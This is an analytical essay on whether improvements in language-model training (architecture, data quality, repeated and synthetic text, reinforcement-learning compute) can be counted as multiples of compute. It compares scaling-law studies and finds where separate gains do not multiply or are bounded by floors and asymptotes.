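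Gundlach and colleagues infer from the joint result that each component has little effect on scaling, without measuring a separate exponent for each. This is reasonable, but a component whose gain grows with scale could offset one whose gain shrinks. A component that matters mainly for stability could also determine whether a much larger run succeeds, and a comparison between successful small runs would miss this.

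The sizes of the gains don't multiply as neatly. In ablation experiments, researchers remove or replace one component at a time and measure how much performance suffers. On a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, Gundlach and colleagues found these gains:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Newer function inside each layer (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17 |
| Newer encoding of word order (rotary instead of sinusoidal) | 1.44 |
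| Stabilizing values before each layer's main operation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of SGD | 1.67 |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | less than 1.05 |

Multiplying the individual estimates for the four reverted components predicts a gain of 3.55 over the retro transformer, but the measured gain was only 1.33. For the full path from the LSTM to the modern transformer, multiplication predicts 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. The second prediction is the first multiplied by a measured gain from the LSTM to the retro transformer, so both are too high by about the same factor, 2.7.

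Gundlach and colleagues compare removing one component from a modern training recipe to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might perform much worse there than in the car it was designed for, so the experiment would exaggerate how much better modern engines are. Removing the component can likewise cause problems that did not exist in the old recipe, where all the parts suited one another.

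The size of the effect depends on how it is measured. The 1.33 figure comes from curves fitted across many model sizes. Measuring the gain from individual training runs instead gives 2.7, much closer to the predicted 3.55. Components probably interact, but the data don't show how strongly.

An analyst can still use one multiplier for a whole recipe when its components interact. Gains multiply exactly along a sequence of complete recipes if the analyst measures each gain at the compute the previous recipe needs. If recipe 2 needs C/f(C) to match recipe 1 with compute C, and recipe 3 has a gain of h over recipe 2, the total gain is f(C) × h(C/f(C)). When both gains are constant, this is their product. The error comes from measuring each component separately inside the newest recipe and multiplying the results as if the components were independent.

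The gain from mixture-of-experts models seems to grow with the compute budget, so the evidence for constant multipliers covers only changes to the components of small dense transformers.

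## Can data be counted as extra compute?

An analyst can count data as extra compute while text is plentiful. As text runs short, replacing it takes more and more compute, until no amount is enough. The word "data" also covers three separate inputs: the number of distinct tokens, the number of times a developer trains on them, and the quality of the text. Repeating tokens uses more compute but no new text, and better text can reduce the compute needed without adding tokens.

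### Repeated text at a discount

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters to find out what repetition is worth. They assumed that text loses a fixed fraction of its value with every further pass. If U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of passes after the first, the training text is worth

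D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

fresh tokens. They estimated the constant R* at about 15. The table applies the formula to 100 billion distinct tokens.

| Passes | Tokens processed (billions) | Effective tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 400 | 372 |
| 16 | 1,600 | 1,048 |
| 64 | 6,400 | 1,578 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1,600 |

The first few repeats of training text are almost as good as fresh text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion tokens.

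Taken alone, D′ is a well-behaved index. Doubling both the distinct and the repeated tokens leaves R unchanged and doubles D′, so D′ is homogeneous of degree one in the two token counts. The exchange rate between distinct and repeated tokens depends only on the number of passes.

The full law is less tidy, because Muennighoff and colleagues also discounted parameters, on the grounds that a model can be too large for its text. For a model larger than U_N, the compute-optimal size for U distinct tokens, the effective number of parameters is

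N′ = U_N + U_N × R_N* × (1 − e^(−R_N/R_N*)),

where R_N is N/U_N − 1, the excess over that size. With 100 million distinct tokens, U_N is about 7 million parameters. At the published value of R_N*, 5.31, a model with 70 million parameters counts as one with 37 million. Doubling the distinct tokens roughly doubles U_N, and the same model then counts as one with 53 million.

For an oversized model, a new token therefore raises both D′ and N′, while a repeated token raises only D′. The number of repeated tokens needed to replace a new one then depends on model size, which violates Leontief's condition. D′ is an exact index only for models no larger than U_N.

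This failure may be an artefact of the fit. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the 2023 team took its Chinchilla constants from another group's training runs. Those constants explained only 71% of the variance among the team's own single-pass runs, while refitted constants explained 99%. With the refitted constants, R_N* rose from 5.31 to 3,294, which nearly removes the discount on parameters. Model size still matters for repetition, but for a different reason.

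### The best number of passes depends on the model

A model that sees the same text too often memorizes it, and its loss on new text rises. No effective-data formula of the kind above can reproduce this, because D′ never falls as R grows. Lovelace and colleagues instead treat repeated tokens as if they were fresh and add a penalty to the Chinchilla law. Its simplest version is

P × R × N/U,

where P is a fitted constant. The penalty is larger for big models and small collections of text.

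They tested a more flexible version by training the models that different laws predicted would be best. With 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, their law predicted that the best model would have 2.2 billion parameters and train for three passes over the data, while the 2023 law predicted 950 million parameters and seven passes. The larger model reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 17.7, compared with 19.3 for the smaller one.

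Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, test separability more cleanly by training models of eight sizes on the same billion distinct tokens and varying the number of passes. The model with 127 million parameters had its lowest loss after about 15 passes, and the model with 2 billion parameters had its lowest after about four. An index of distinct and repeated tokens would therefore have to rank 15 passes above four for the small model and below four for the large one. Gorman's version of the condition rules out this kind of reversal.

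The penalty they measured for repetition, compared with training on the same amount of fresh text, is nearly proportional to R × N/U. This is close to the penalty Lovelace and colleagues found with different data. The loss also depends on the order of repetition, which token counts don't capture. Reading each portion of text several times in a row, instead of going through the whole collection before repeating it, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte at identical token counts.

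The kind of text and the training recipe also matter. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that mathematical text can be repeated with fairly little harm, while results with Wikipedia text worsen sharply beyond two repetitions. Lovelace and colleagues cut P by about 70% by using ten times the usual weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training.

One can keep the idea of effective data by letting R* vary. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) makes R* a function of model size and distinct tokens per parameter. At 20 distinct tokens per parameter, the paper's constants give an R* of about 11 for a model with 50 million parameters and about 1.5 for one with 7 billion. The value for 7 billion is an extrapolation, since the largest model in the paper had 600 million parameters.

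Qin and colleagues found that repeated data loses value as tokens per parameter increase, whereas Chai and Xiong found that it gains value. Chai and Xiong attribute the disagreement to Qin and colleagues' method, which infers the value of a repeat from a fitted scaling law. Where the loss curve is nearly flat, a small error in loss becomes a large error in tokens. Reading the value off measured curves, as Chai and Xiong did, seems safer. Both results come from models far smaller than commercial ones, and neither supports using the same discount for repeated data in all models.

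### A floor that compute cannot lower

If repeating the data eventually stops helping, a developer might still spend more compute on a larger model. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how much this could help with a fixed 200 million tokens of web text in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters and tuned each training recipe. When the loss kept falling with more compute, they extrapolated it to unlimited compute.

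| Recipe | Lowest loss with 200 million tokens |
|---|---|
| Standard training, with the best size and number of passes | 3.75 |
| Much stronger weight decay, ever larger models | 3.43 |
| Averaging the predictions of ever more 300-million-parameter models | 3.27 |
| Averaging ever more models of ever larger size | 3.17 |

The first figure is a measured minimum, because larger models did worse under the standard recipe. The rest are estimated asymptotes. For strong weight decay, the fitted loss is 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, with N in billions of parameters. By this formula, no model reaches a loss of 3.43, but a model with about 5 billion parameters reaches 3.44 and one with about 46 billion reaches 3.431.

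A larger dataset has a lower loss floor. Once a dataset is large enough that a model trained on it with a feasible amount of compute gets below 3.43, no amount of compute can match that model using the same recipe and only 200 million tokens. On a chart with data on the horizontal axis and compute on the vertical axis, the isoquant gets steeper as data shrinks and never crosses the vertical line where the floor equals the target loss. An index such as compute times data has no such limit, because more compute can always offset less data in a product.

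The floor depends on the recipe as well as the text. Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the best recipe's floor of 3.17. That estimate relies on two successive extrapolations, but an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models that they trained was still worth 3.75 times as much text.

They repeated the exercise with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found nearly the same exponent on data for every recipe, between 0.23 and 0.24. If that holds, using the better recipe is equivalent to multiplying the data by a constant factor at every scale. This is the data equivalent of a compute-augmenting improvement, and an index of effective data could include it. However, each curve is based on four points, most of which are themselves extrapolated.

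Extra text also helps larger models more. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 to 400 million distinct tokens, tuning the number of passes and the weight decay each time. Extra text reduced the loss more in the larger models, whereas the Chinchilla law predicts the same reduction at every model size because it adds a separate term for data. They fitted a law that couples model size and data, leaving the runs with 400 million tokens out of the fit. Its typical error on those runs was 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla form.

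### Better text at the same budget

Data quality is harder to measure, because models trained and tested on different text do not have comparable losses. So in an experiment published in September 2026, researchers scored every model on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. They took one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The collections ranged from OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to pick out useful pages.

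They trained combinations of the seven recipes and seven collections with the same tokenizer, at budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and looked for the best model size each time. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the improvement in text since 2019 was equivalent to using 12.0 times as much compute, and the improvement in recipes was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much. At 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, they trained all 49 combinations. A sum of one effect for the recipe and one for the text explained 88% of the variance in scores, and they concluded that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent.

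If the two changes were fully independent, their compute gains would multiply. The experiment also measured them together, so we can check the figures.

| Change | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe only | 1.24 | 3.7 |
| Text only | 1.51 | 12 |
| The two multiplied | 1.87 | 44 |
| Both, measured together | 1.57 | 15 |

Multiplying the separate gains overstates the joint gain by a factor of three. A developer who has already switched to the new text gets a further 1.25-fold gain from the new recipe, rather than 3.7-fold. The same happened with the architectural changes that Gundlach and colleagues measured one at a time.

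### Why the gains might not multiply

Scale dependence could account for part of the shortfall. A model trained on the new text needs only a twelfth of the compute to match one trained on the old text, so the gain from the recipe now applies at about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP instead of 10¹⁹, and it will be smaller there if recipes help less at small budgets. But for the gain to fall from 3.7 to 1.25 over that range, it would have to grow with compute with an exponent of 0.44. The exponent for the switch from LSTMs to transformers was only 0.28, and it would be surprising if GPT-2 and OLMo-2 differed more in this respect than an LSTM and a transformer do.

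The curve that converts scores into compute may also bend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old recipe on the old text scores 30 points at some budget, 31 at ten times that budget and 33 at a hundred times. At the original budget, better text alone adds one point and a better recipe alone adds one point, so each is worth a tenfold increase in compute. Together they add two points, for a score of 32, which the old recipe and text would reach with about 32 times the compute. The score gains add, but the combined compute gain is less than the hundredfold gain expected from multiplying the two separate ones. Benchmarks on which weak models barely beat guessing could easily produce such a curve.

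Noise could also explain why the joint gain is smaller than the product of the two separate gains. The published intervals cover one standard deviation, and the interval for the joint gain runs from 1.49 to 1.65. Multiplying the lower ends of the two separate intervals gives 1.73, which is above that range. If the errors are independent, the discrepancy is a little over two standard errors. However, the researchers think the true uncertainty about recipes is larger than their intervals because they tuned few settings. They also used the smallest budget at which each model reached the target score, so a lucky run can exaggerate a gain, and multiplying two separate gains includes that bias twice.

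Better recipes and better text may also partly fix the same problem. For instance, a more robust optimizer may help less when the text contains less junk. The exchange rate between recipe and compute would then depend on the data, and an index of recipe and compute alone would be wrong. The experiment can't distinguish this from a bent curve, but a forecaster who multiplies the separate gains makes the same error either way.

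The 88% figure is weak evidence that the effects of data and recipe simply add up. In an invented example, the old recipe scores 30 on old text and 34 on new text, while the new recipe scores 33 on old text and 35 on new text. If the effects simply added up, the last score would be 37, yet a sum of separate effects still explains 93% of the variance in the four scores. The real grid also has only one training run per cell, so there is no way to tell how much of the remaining 12% is interaction and how much is chance.

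The grid also cannot show that data and recipe are separable from compute, because all 49 models used the same 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Testing this would require repeating the grid at several compute budgets, ideally far apart.

Those budgets would also have to be large enough for text to run out. At 20 tokens per parameter, a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP trains a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens, and even OpenWebText has about 9 billion. So the experiment compared text quality in runs that were mostly too short to use up the text. In a short run, a developer who keeps only the best tenth of a collection gets the full benefit of the better text. But a longer run that processes as many tokens as the whole collection holds needs ten passes over that tenth, and Chai and Xiong's results suggest that a large model may do worse after ten passes than after four.

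### Is algorithmic progress mostly data progress?

An analyst who credits algorithms with all the progress that compute doesn't explain will count better training data as better algorithms. Some people who train language models think this has happened on a large scale. They cite Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025, which has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, but performs far better. They attribute most of the difference to data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions similar to those in benchmarks. Spending on data also supports this view, since Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that sell labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

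This argument rests on experience rather than measurement, but the experiment with seven recipes and seven text collections supports it at small scale. On a logarithmic scale, the text accounts for 92% of the joint 15-fold gain if it changes first and 52% if the recipe changes first.

The researchers who ran the experiment give two good reasons not to apply that share to frontier models. Small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, so they may benefit more than larger models from careful data selection. Much work on recipes also helps keep very large runs stable or fit them on the available hardware, and those problems don't arise in a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP.

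Gundlach and colleagues' total leaves only a factor of 6.5 of Ho and colleagues' estimate unexplained. This is only weak evidence against the data view, because both totals measure how well models predict standard text, and data may contribute to the abilities people pay for without improving that prediction much. Training on exam questions, for example, could raise benchmark scores a great deal and barely change the loss on standard text.

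The distinction between better data and better algorithms matters for forecasting, although some argue that it doesn't because companies will keep improving both. A better optimizer can be reused in a run a hundred times larger, but selecting better text from the web leaves a smaller stock, which the larger run will use up sooner.

### Turning compute into text

Developers can get around a shortage of training text by having a model write more. If this worked without limit, they could always produce more data by using more compute.

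The conversion works to some extent. Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model on their 200 million tokens, had it generate new text, and trained a fresh model of the same size on the real and generated text together. The new model did better than the one that generated the text. Its loss was about 3.43, the limit that the recipe with strong weight decay approaches as the number of parameters grows without bound. Using text from an ensemble of eight models lowered the loss to 3.36. The process added no new information about the world, so the gain must come from using the original tokens more fully.

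Commercial projects mostly have a model rephrase existing documents. In the lecture *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, NVIDIA researcher Tramel (2026) simply adds the FLOP used to write the text to the FLOP used to train on it. He applies this method to BeyondWeb, a project whose rephrased text let an 8-billion-parameter model match the accuracy of one trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, an older web collection.

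| Training text | Tokens needed | Training FLOP | Generation FLOP | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama | 180 billion | 8.6 × 10²¹ | 0 | 1 |
| BeyondWeb, written by a model with 3 billion parameters | 23.2 billion | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 6.9 |
| BeyondWeb, written by a model with 8 billion parameters | 23.2 billion | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 3.7 × 10²⁰ | 5.8 |

Leaving out the compute used for generation would raise the gain to 7.8. Tramel's count ignores the compute that the generating model uses to read the source documents, which could be as much as generation itself uses. If an index omits both, it attributes to the recipe performance that came from extra compute. The omitted amount is modest for one training run, and smaller still per run if several runs share the text. NVIDIA sells the hardware for this work and Tramel builds tools for it, so his favourable view of synthetic data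 deserves some caution, although the arithmetic is easy to check.

Synthetic text is more useful when mixed with real text. According to Tramel, a study of more than 1,000 models found that purely synthetic text did no better than ordinary web text, while a mix of one-third rephrased and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster. A synthetic token is therefore more useful to a developer who has plenty of real ones. Models trained repeatedly on their own output also lose rare words and facts, though mixing in real text largely prevents this.

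Qin and colleagues found that additional paraphrases, like repeats, eventually stop helping. Under their fitted law, at 20 tokens per parameter, unlimited paraphrasing adds the equivalent of 18 times the original text for a model with 50 million parameters, but only 3% for one with 7 billion. BeyondWeb reported a large gain for a model with 8 billion parameters, but the two studies differ in what they tested. Qin and colleagues extrapolated more than tenfold in model size, used a small model to write the paraphrases, and measured the loss on ordinary web text. BeyondWeb drew on abundant source text and measured benchmark accuracy, which can improve when a model rewrites a web page as a clear explanation or a list of questions and answers. Rephrasing can greatly reduce the compute needed to learn from a large stock of text, but there is much less evidence that it can substitute for that stock.

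## Can reinforcement-learning compute be added to pretraining compute?

RL compute can't be added to pretraining compute FLOP for FLOP. The benefit of a unit of RL compute depends on the base model, the problems and the amount of RL already done, and weak pretraining limits performance in a way that more RL does not overcome. When one team systematically varied both kinds of compute in chess, a weighted sum of the logarithms of the two fit the results much better than a sum of FLOP would have.

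### What the compute pays for

In each RL step, the model makes several attempts at each problem in a batch. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) count 2N FLOP for generating each token, where N is the number of parameters. Many recipes also run each attempt through a frozen copy of the model to stop the trained one from drifting too far, which adds another 2N per token. The update takes 6N per token, as in pretraining, so the total is 10N per token, or 8N without the frozen copy. This total excludes scoring, which takes almost no compute when a simple rule checks the answer but can take a lot when the grader is itself a large model.

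Even an accurate FLOP count is a poor common unit, because developers pay for chips by the hour and RL usually performs fewer operations per chip-hour than pretraining. This is because a model writes its RL attempts one token at a time, which leaves more of each chip's capacity idle. Shen and colleagues report about 160 GPU-hours for 2,000 RL steps with a 50-million-parameter model. If every attempt had run to the maximum length, the run would have used about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or roughly 1% of what the chips could do in that time at full speed. Very small models use chips inefficiently in any kind of training, so the gap should be narrower for large ones.

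The same number of RL FLOP can also give different results depending on how developers divide them. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues split RL compute into problems per step, attempts per problem, and number of steps. They found that the best number of attempts per problem rises with the budget until it levels off, while the number of problems per step matters little within a moderate range. Total RL compute is therefore a valid index only for developers who choose the best split, as is the product of parameters and tokens in pretraining. The effect of the split may be small in some set-ups. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports nearly identical curves for 8 to 32 attempts per problem when the total number of attempts per step stays the same.

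Some RL compute teaches the model nothing. The usual algorithms compare attempts at the same problem, so a problem gives no signal about which attempts to imitate if they all pass or all fail. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, eight independent attempts will include both a pass and a failure in only 8% of cases. If it solves the problem half the time, that figure rises to 99%. A better base model can therefore get useful feedback about 13 times as often from the same problems and number of attempts.

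### A test for better RL recipes

The S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted to their RL runs has the formula

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M/C)^B).

R is the share of attempts that succeed on held-out problems, C is RL compute, and R₀ is the score before RL. A is the asymptote. M, written as C_mid in the paper, is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

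They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 others, with 16 attempts at each. The whole study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, including one run of 100,000. They fitted the curve to the first half of that run, and the second half followed it closely. Three repeats of a shorter run gave values of A within about 0.02 of one another, which helps judge whether a difference between recipes is larger than the variation between runs.

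The formula gives a direct test of whether an improvement acts like more compute. Suppose an old recipe has midpoint M₁ and steepness B₁, a new one has M₂ and B₂, and both start from the same score and have the same asymptote. Setting their scores equal gives the compute-equivalent gain when the old recipe uses compute C:

f(C) = (M₁/M₂) × (C/M₁)^(1 − B₁/B₂).

If only the midpoint changes, the second factor is one and the gain is M₁/M₂ at every scale, so the improvement is compute-augmenting. If B changes, the gain depends on C, so the improvement is scale-dependent.

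A change in the asymptote, A, is more serious. One change Khatri and colleagues tested raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. The table uses those two values. The other parameters are the same for both recipes and purely illustrative: a starting score of 0.20, a steepness of 2 and a midpoint of one unit of compute.

| Compute used by the new recipe | Its score | Compute the old recipe needs | Compute-equivalent gain |
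|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.405 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 1.5 | 0.484 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 1.8 | 0.513 | 6.8 | 3.8 |
| 2.0 | 0.528 | none is enough | undefined |

An analyst who measured the gain only at one unit of compute would get a modest 1.3 and could not tell from it that the gain is undefined at two units.

### Which changes pass the test?

Most of the changes that Khatri and colleagues tried belong to the scale-dependent group or the group with no equivalent. In the table, "loss" means the rule that turns scores into parameter updates. DAPO, GSPO and CISPO are three versions of this rule.

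| Change | Reported effect | Can it count as more compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing attempts continuously while the model trains, instead of in separate batches | Higher B, similar A | Yes, but the factor depends on scale |
| CISPO instead of DAPO, within the final recipe | B of 2.01 instead of 1.77, similar A | Yes, but the factor depends on scale |
| CISPO or GSPO instead of DAPO, tested on an early recipe | Much higher A | Not above the old asymptote |
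| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, tested on an early recipe | A rises from 0.52 to 0.61 | Not above the old asymptote |
| Dropping problems that the model already solves at least 90% of the time | Higher A | Not above the old asymptote |
| Larger batches | Slower at first, higher A | Not above the old asymptote |
| Longer attempts, up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Lower B, higher midpoint, higher A | Not above the old asymptote |
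| Different ways of normalizing the scores | Little change | Nothing to count |

No row shows a change in the midpoint alone, partly because Khatri and colleagues mostly report A and B and treat B and the midpoint together as efficiency. The study therefore gives no clear example of better RL methods acting as a constant multiplier of compute, but it doesn't rule one out.

The compute-equivalent gain can depend only weakly on scale. With the two values of B for CISPO and DAPO, it grows as the 0.12th power of compute, or by a factor of 1.3 for every tenfold increase, so a constant multiplier would be a tolerable approximation over one or two orders of magnitude. Larger batches and longer attempts are harder to handle because their curves cross the old recipe's curve. Both have a gain below one in a small run and overtake the old recipe at larger scale.

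The unit of compute also matters. Continuous writing raises B mainly because chips spend less time idle. Khatri and colleagues measure compute in GPU-hours, so the reduced idle time makes the recipe look better. If they measured it in FLOP, much of the saving would disappear.

The same change can also belong in different rows depending on the rest of the recipe. More precise arithmetic raised the asymptote a great deal on the early recipe. When the team removed it from the final recipe, the 8-billion-parameter model reached nearly the same asymptote, although a larger mixture-of-experts model still benefited from it. The choice of loss showed the same pattern. The paper's abstract lists the choice of problems among the changes that mainly affect efficiency, but dropping easy problems raised the asymptote in a separate test. So a forecaster can't assume that a change that raises the asymptote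 in one recipe will do so in another.

### A straight line or an S-curve?

Whether an improvement has a compute equivalent depends on which curve one believes. The main alternative to the S-curve is a straight line against the logarithm of compute,

R(C) = R₀ + b × log(C/C₀),

where b is the slope and C₀ is the compute at which the line passes through R₀. A line has no asymptote short of a perfect score. Any score that a new recipe reaches, the old one reaches too with enough compute, and if the two lines have the same slope the gain is constant.

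The October 2026 study *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* fitted both forms almost perfectly to the first 200 steps of two RL runs with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The researchers then extended the runs to 350 steps. The run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the run trained on mathematics and code began to flatten, so the line increasingly overpredicted its scores.

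Their theory suggests why the early data can't settle the matter. In a simplified model where RL only shifts probability among solution methods the model already has, both curves approximate the true path, with an error that grows at most with the square of the range of progress covered. The error stays below 1% over ranges of up to 30%. Either curve should therefore fit such a range very well, so an excellent fit is not evidence for or against a ceiling at ten times the compute.

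### Can one number describe the base model?

The base model is analogous to electricity in Solow's two-stage case only if one number can describe it. Pretraining loss is the obvious candidate. If it is sufficient, two base models with the same loss should gain equally from the same RL.

Shen and colleagues tested something close to this in chess. They pretrained models of ten sizes on records of human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning written as sequences of moves, and then used RL on puzzles where each position has one correct move. The reward is one if the model finds every move in the solution and zero otherwise. They ran RL from 36 combinations of model size and pretraining length, using models with 20 million to 680 million parameters, and fitted a joint law for the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt:

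R = f(L) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(C_RL ÷ 10²⁰).

L is pretraining loss, N is parameters, T is pretraining tokens and C_RL is RL compute in FLOP. The level f falls exponentially as loss rises, following f(L) = a + b × e^(−cL). The slope g, which is how much the score rises for each tenfold increase in RL compute, is the sum of a constant, a multiple of log T and a multiple of log N.

In this law, loss alone determines the score at 10²⁰ FLOP of RL, but not how quickly the score rises with RL compute. That slope also depends on tokens (T) and parameters (N), and refits that leave out one model size at a time give coefficients of about 0.017 on log₁₀ T and 0.010 on log₁₀ N. If two base models have equal loss but one has a tenth of the parameters and ten times the tokens, the smaller one gains about 0.8 percentage points more from every tenfold increase in RL compute. By Leontief's condition, no single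 number can stand for parameters and tokens, because the rate at which one can substitute for the other depends on how much RL follows.

The violation is small, though. The law's predicted slopes for held-out models are typically off by 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points, about as much as the difference between these two models. The condition would hold exactly if parameters and tokens affected the slope only through the loss. On puzzles of intermediate difficulty, the loss alone predicted the slope reasonably well. It did worse on an easier set, partly because the strongest models were close to the top score and had little left to gain.

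Loss also predicts scores better as RL goes on. A curve in loss explains 70% of the variance in scores before RL and 98% of the variance in the fitted scores at 10²⁰ FLOP. Some of the differences between base models that loss doesn't explain seem to disappear with enough RL.

This is the best evidence so far that a base model can serve as Solow's intermediate good, but it comes from a favourable case. All the models share one architecture, one source of text and a vocabulary of 81 tokens, and predicting human moves is close to the task that RL then trains. The team repeated the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text and found the same pattern across 14 checkpoints. But those checkpoints came from a single pretraining run, in which loss fell as the number of tokens rose, so the experiment could not compare models with equal loss and different training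 histories.

### What RL can't make up for

Even if pretraining loss describes the base model perfectly, RL compute may be unable to replace the pretraining that lowers that loss. Shen and colleagues ran RL on a 20-million-parameter chess model for long enough that performance leveled off, so they could estimate an asymptote for each of ten checkpoints. The estimates ranged from 12% to 47% of puzzles solved, and a linear function of pretraining loss explained 90% of the variation.

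On a chart with pretraining compute on one axis and RL compute on the other, the isoquant for a 30% score would therefore approach infinite RL compute before it reached the weakest checkpoints. Isoquants for text and compute have the same shape when text runs short. The logarithmic law has no such limit, and its developers note that it describes only the part of each run before performance flattens. Its predictions are also less accurate for larger models. When they refitted it without the 680-million-parameter model, its typical error on that model was 4.8 percentage points, compared with 1.3 to 1.7 for the smaller sizes.

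Language models show a similar dependence on the base model. Khatri and colleagues' larger mixture-of-experts model passed the best score of the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of its RL compute. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems. They fitted a power law to the failure rate F, the share of test problems the model gets wrong:

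log F = −k(N) × log C + E(N), with k(N) = K ÷ (1 + N₀/N).

K and N₀ are constants, and E(N) sets the starting level. With a k of 0.1, chosen for illustration, tenfold more RL compute would cut failures by a fifth. Because k rises with model size, a tenfold increase cuts failures by a larger proportion in a bigger model, but this advantage levels off above about 32 billion parameters. At small compute budgets, the 32-billion-parameter model outperformed the 72-billion-parameter model because each of its training steps used less compute, which allowed more steps.

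Model size alone cannot describe the base model, however. Tan and colleagues gave the same training to Llama 3 models and found a law of the same form but worse scores. The 70-billion-parameter Llama peaked at about 50% and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen at about 59%. Loss might account for the difference, but nobody can check this directly, because the two families use different tokenizers and different text. The contrast can be starker on tasks outside the subject of training. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, a Qwen model and a Gemma model were trained on the same mathematics problems, and their scores moved in opposite directions on many other tasks. If RL compute raises a score for one base model and lowers it for another, its exchange rate with pretraining compute has a different sign for each model.

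### The problems matter too

The supply of problems is a third input. For a given base model, Cheng and colleagues built an easy set of problems, which the model solved 30% to 60% of the time, and a hard set, which it solved at most 6% of the time. More attempts per problem helped on both sets, by making the model more consistent on easy problems and letting it find rare solutions to hard ones. Hard problems also needed more update steps before the model made progress, which left less of the compute budget for extra attempts.

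"Hard" here means hard for a particular base model, so better pretraining turns hard problems into easy ones. The value of RL compute relative to a stock of problems therefore depends on pretraining, and an index of RL compute and problems alone would be wrong. Combining RL compute with pretraining compute is also difficult, because the exchange rate between them depends on the problem set. A developer whose problems are all too easy gets little from more RL compute and would do better to use the compute for pretraining, but this isn't true of a developer with a wide range of problems.

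This limit is less restrictive than the corresponding limit on text because a developer can reuse RL problems many times, with the model writing new attempts on each pass. When Tan and colleagues kept the total number of training examples fixed and repeated a smaller set of problems up to 25 times, the results were about as good as with distinct problems, but they saw clear overfitting at 100 repetitions. By comparison, only about four passes over the pretraining text were useful for Chai and Xiong's 2-billion-parameter model. Cheng and colleagues report earlier overfitting with small sets of easy problems, so 25 repetitions are not safe for every collection.

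### Does the best share of RL stay constant?

If the technology is homothetic and relative prices are fixed, the best share of compute for RL stays constant as the budget grows. For example, suppose the score is a × log P + b × log R, where P is pretraining compute, R is RL compute, and a FLOP costs the same in either stage. The score is highest when RL gets b/(a + b) of the total. If tenfold more pretraining compute adds 6 points and tenfold more RL compute adds 2, the best share for RL is a quarter. If tenfold more pretraining compute later adds only 4 points, that share rises to a third.

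Companies have raised their RL compute. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. They also cite a more than tenfold increase in RL compute from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, and a similar increase from xAI's Grok-3 to Grok-4. They cite these increases without pretraining figures, so we can't calculate RL compute as a share of pretraining compute for these models.

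A rising RL share doesn't by itself show that the technology is non-homothetic. Laboratories began with almost no large-scale RL, so their shares would have risen even if the best share had never moved. A developer that started where R1-Zero did and multiplied its RL compute by ten, with no change in pretraining, would go from 3.6% of the total to 27%. If the best share had been about a quarter all along, the whole increase would be catching up. Recipes also improved over the same period, which would raise the best share at any given budget. The public figures can't separate these explanations, but later ones would, because catching up ends at a plateau, while a non-homothetic technology keeps shifting the share as budgets grow.

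The chess experiment avoids the problem because Shen and colleagues could search directly for the best split between pretraining and RL compute. Under their fitted law, the best RL share is about 20% at the budget where the 50-million-parameter model becomes the best choice, and about 28% where the 680-million-parameter model does. In the measured runs with the 20-million-parameter model, the best share rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. The best share rises because extra pretraining helps less as the loss approaches its floor, and because more pretraining makes the RL curve steeper.

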